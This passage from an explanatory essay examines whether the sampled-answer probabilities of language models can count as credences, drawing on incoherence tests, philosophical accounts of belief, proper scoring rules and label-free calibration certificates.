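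High confidence could also make the results look better than they are. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B had almost no incoherence on Dragonevskiy's main measure, but most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Such extreme probabilities easily satisfy paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity checks, so he now recommends reading the incoherence figures alongside a measure of confidence.

Dragonevskiy measured token probabilities for questions that the models answered immediately. Cluster probabilities sampled at a temperature of 1 should improve by a similar amount for the same questions. Coherence with open questions may not improve, because his penalties compare only questions that already contain the answer. A model could learn to say "yes" and "no" coherently without changing how often it says "Canberra" in reply to an open question. Reinforcement learning could also penalize the difference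 between the share of sampled answers that name Canberra and the share that say "yes" when the question suggests it. Each training step would then need many samples, and the penalty would have to allow for sampling noise.

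## What does incoherence show about credence?

If a model's cluster probabilities are incoherent, it is tempting to conclude that they aren't its credences. The argument runs:

1. A system's credences in logically related propositions are coherent.
2. The model's cluster probabilities for those propositions are incoherent.
3. So its cluster probabilities are not its credences.

The second premise is probably true of some current models, though most of the evidence is indirect. The first is harder to defend. Even if both are true, the model might still have credences that its sampled answers don't reveal.

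### Incoherent people still have credences

The usual principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that credences *should* obey the probability axioms. This doesn't imply that incoherent probabilities aren't credences, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that someone who exceeds it isn't driving. In the 2020 election experiment, the sum of people's probabilities for Biden and Trump winning the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.248, and it would be odd to infer that they had no opinions about the election.

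De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, assume that people can have incoherent credences and ask how they should respond to new evidence. Under the standard rule, someone who learns B sets their new credence in A by dividing their old credence in "A and B" by their old credence in B. Someone who gave 0.4 to "A and B" and 0.3 to B would then get a credence of about 1.33 in A, which is above the maximum of 1. De Bona and Staffel therefore extend a betting argument to find an updating standard that works from any starting credences.

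If incoherent credences exist, some are presumably better than others. In an earlier paper, *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent, such as moving part of the way towards the nearest coherent credences, always improve accuracy. Moving the Canberra pair halfway, from 0.85 and 0.35 to 0.80 and 0.30, lowers the total squared error by 0.015 whether or not Canberra is the capital. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek describes a similar argument by Staffel, in which such a move also reduces the losses that a bookie could inflict. Konek thinks the argument needs only a small change.

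A more coherent pair of probabilities can be less accurate, though. The pair 0.10 and 0.92 sums to 1.02, so it is much closer to coherence than the original pair. But if Canberra is the capital, its squared error is 1.66, compared with 0.145 for the original.

### How much coherence does belief require?

The first premise is more promising if coherence is part of what makes something a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, attribute a view of this kind to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis. Davidson argued that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs largely fit together. But people's beliefs meet this standard, so it demands much less than the first premise does.

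Herrmann and Levinstein apply the idea to patterns of activation inside a model, which a small classifier called a probe can decode. They propose four requirements for calling such a pattern belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the probability axioms, covers logical combinations of statements, and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
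- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

All four requirements come in degrees with no cut-off, so a large violation of coherence counts against a candidate for credence without ruling it out. The violation would count for less if the other three requirements were well satisfied. Most people satisfy those three well. For example, they act on their opinions about elections even when those opinions are incoherent.

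Cluster probability is hard to count as a credence on this account. Unless the answer is one word, no single run of the network computes the share of answers that name Canberra. The share describes the model's behaviour over many runs, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. At most, the share could measure a belief-like state inside the network.

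The first premise is true by definition for behaviourists, who, as Keeling and Street explain, derive credences from choices. If someone's choices satisfy certain conditions, a theorem by Leonard Savage gives a probability function that represents the person as maximising expected utility. This function is always coherent, and choices that break the conditions don't yield one. But cluster probabilities summarise answers to questions, not choices between options, so behaviourists would have no reason to call them credences even if they were coherent. In Keeling and Street's view, most researchers who attribute credences to models don't mean credences in this behaviourist sense.

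### Faulty readouts and misread questions

A readout can be incoherent even when the state it is supposed to measure is coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an example from their earlier work on probes. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences, so their failure is not evidence about what the model believed. Sampling can fail in a similar way, for example when a low temperature exaggerates the differences between answers.

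If two readouts measured the same credence, they should also roughly agree on which questions the model is unsure about. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this for Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model. They selected the 10 per cent of questions with the highest semantic entropy and the 10 per cent with the lowest P(True), a token probability. Questions in both groups made up 8.0 per cent of all those selected, compared with about 5.3 per cent for two random selections. Some mismatch is expected, because entropy depends on every answer and P(True) on only one. But agreement this close to chance suggests that at least one of these measures is a poor guide to credence. Chen and colleagues point out that we can't tell which, because nobody can observe how uncertain a model is.

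The tester may also have misunderstood the question. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites an example from the documentation of Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities. Jev returned 0.22 for one question when the user requested a single probability, but only 0.01 for "yes" when the user requested a choice between "yes" and "no". These answers are incoherent if both numbers are probabilities of the same proposition. If the second is the probability that "yes" is the better option, 0.01 may be reasonable for a claim that is probably false.

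Kato also shows that a tester who leaves out a possible answer can record a violation where there is none. Suppose a text must be an entailment, a contradiction or neutral, and a model correctly gives these labels 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A tester who forgets "neutral" will expect the first two to sum to 1 and record a violation of 0.3. Leaving out a doubtful *constraint* is safer, because it can only make a test more lenient.

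We could explain away any contradiction by supposing that the model understood the questions differently, so this defence needs evidence of its own. Misreading "not", for example, didn't seem to explain Qwen3.8-27B's failures on negated questions.

### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street give reasons, independent of coherence, for doubting cluster probabilities. They consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. The best argument for credences would be that they explain what models can do, such as move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe it, but statistical patterns in language might explain this equally well. Probes can predict from a model's activations, with better than chance accuracy, whether a statement is true. This doesn't show that the model has beliefs, because probes could also do this by detecting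 desires that happened to correlate with the truth. A model might also represent statements as simply true or false, with no degree of confidence.

If models have credences, these presumably depend on the model's weights and not on the user's sampling settings, but the shares of sampled answers depend on both. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off deals with that problem, but even then Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would make the shares match the credences.

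Yes/no questions have a further problem, which is that some answers express a degree of confidence themselves. One proposal is that a model's credence equals the total probability of "yes" and its synonyms, which is the cluster probability of "yes" when the model answers in one word. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are "yes", 12 are "probably" and 18 are "no". The credence is 0.70 if "probably" doesn't count as "yes", 0.82 if it does, and 0.80 if we discard it. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine how often a model says "probably" with the confidence that the word expresses.

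How we treat "probably" also affects coherence. If 20 of 100 answers to the negated question are "yes" and the rest are "no", the probabilities of "yes" to the original and negated questions sum to 0.90, 1.02 or 1.00, depending on that choice.

### Coherence without credence

A system can pass coherence tests without having any credences. Take a program that receives a text and three labels, exactly one of which applies. It returns 1/3 whenever someone asks whether a particular label applies, and 2/3 whenever someone asks whether a label doesn't apply. The three labels sum to 1, and so does each pair of a statement and its negation, but the program never reads the text. (A model that avoids committing itself can pass weaker tests in much the same way.)

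More informative answers can also be coherent without being beliefs about the real world. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a pattern in the network might track whether a statement is true in some *other* possible world, or whether most Westerners believe it. For example, a system that tracked the facts of one fictional world would give coherent answers about which city is its capital. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that the probing method of Burns and colleagues, which relies mainly on coherence, was fragile. They attribute this to the large number of such patterns, and therefore require accuracy and use as well as coherence.

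### Some other probabilities would always do better

Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set would have a lower squared error whatever turned out to be true, and that no set improves on a coherent one in this way. The theorem applies to a model's probabilities whether or not they are credences.

The theorem also holds for many other scores, provided that they are strictly proper. This means that a forecaster who wants the best expected score has to report her actual probability. Suppose she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. If she reports x, she expects a squared error of

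0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x²,

which is lowest at x = 0.7. Absolute error isn't proper. It would give her an expected error of 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, which is lowest at x = 1, so she would do best to exaggerate.

The guarantee can fail if the score isn't proper. Under absolute error, for example, the Canberra pair has a total error of 0.5 if Canberra is the capital and 1.5 if it isn't. No other pair of probabilities has a lower total error in both cases, because the totals for the two cases sum to 2 for every pair.

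If the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to a total that differs from 1 by a gap of g, moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers the total squared error by g²/2, and no other pair guarantees a larger reduction. The average gap for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities is 0.293, so the average reduction is at least 0.043 per pair. This is modest, since answering 0.5 to everything gives a total squared error of 0.5 per pair, but it doesn't depend on which labels are right.

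Kato warns that a better score doesn't always mean better calibration. The forecaster in the first section, who covered ten cities, was perfectly calibrated but incoherent. In five of her cities, she gave rain 0.70 and dry weather 0.40. The nearest coherent values are 0.65 and 0.35, but it rained in three of the five, so both values are off by 0.05 from the observed frequencies. The same happens in the other five cities. Switching to the coherent values therefore improves her squared error in every city but makes her calibration worse.

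### Detecting miscalibration without the right answers

A calibrated forecaster can be incoherent on individual questions, but its *average* probabilities must be coherent. If it is calibrated on each kind of question, its average probability for that kind equals the fraction of the statements that are true, and these fractions always obey the laws of probability.

We can use incoherence to put a lower limit on miscalibration without knowing any right answers. Suppose a model's average "yes" probability is a for a set of statements and b for their negations. If a share f of the statements is true, these averages are off by |a − f| and |b − (1 − f)|. Whatever f is, the two errors sum to at least |a + b − 1|, so the average calibration error across the two sets is at least |a + b − 1|/2.

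For Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, the averages were 0.238 and 0.498, which sum to 0.736, or 0.264 short of 1. The calibration error was therefore at least 0.13. For its stated confidence, the averages were 0.342 and 0.713, which sum to 1.055, so we can prove only that the error was at least about 0.03. Many of the individual violations went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Kato calls such limits certificates and shows that we can sometimes prove more by using information beyond the averages. In one invented example, a model gives four pairs of answers equally often.

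| "Is it true?" | "Is it false?" | Distance of the sum from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both columns of answers average 0.50, so the averages are uninformative. Suppose the answers to the first question are always right. Then the answer of 0.50 to the second question is calibrated, because half of those statements are false. But the statements that get 0.75 are all false and those that get 0.25 are all true, so these answers are off by 0.25. The average error is therefore 0.125 for the second question and 0.0625 over both. Kato proves that no other assignment of truth and falsehood gives a smaller error. Half the average distance in the last column is 0.1875, so anyone who reported that figure as miscalibration would be claiming three times as much as they could prove from the answers.

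To find such limits in general, Kato uses a bettor who chooses the stake on each question from the answer to that question alone. The bettor then assumes the worst possible outcome for each set of linked questions. Any average profit that remains is a lower limit on the calibration error.

Kato applied this method to four systems: Jev, the open model Eikos-4B, its base model Qwen3.5-4B, and a small entailment classifier. The systems sorted news stories into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14. Each certificate uses between 2,000 and 10,000 texts.

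| System | News stories | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | not tested |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.070 | 0.032 |

Jev did not meet the criterion for the full encyclopedia test in a pilot with 200 texts. When Kato compared the answers with the correct topics, the estimated calibration errors were larger than the certificates in all seven cases, as they should be. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths as large as these estimates. The simplest method, which uses only averages, gave certificates that were nearly as large or slightly larger in most cases.

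None of these probabilities came from sampling and clustering answers, but the method based on averages would work well for cluster probabilities. Sampling noise largely cancels out in an average, so one sampled answer per question would be enough if there were many questions. Suppose a model answers 5,000 yes/no questions and their negations once each, and says "yes" to 62 per cent of the questions and 53 per cent of the negations. The two rates add up to 1.15, with a standard error of about 0.01, so the calibration error of the model's cluster probabilities is at least about 0.075. You couldn't tell from the sum which answers were wrong, and the model could be miscalibrated even if the sum were exactly 1.
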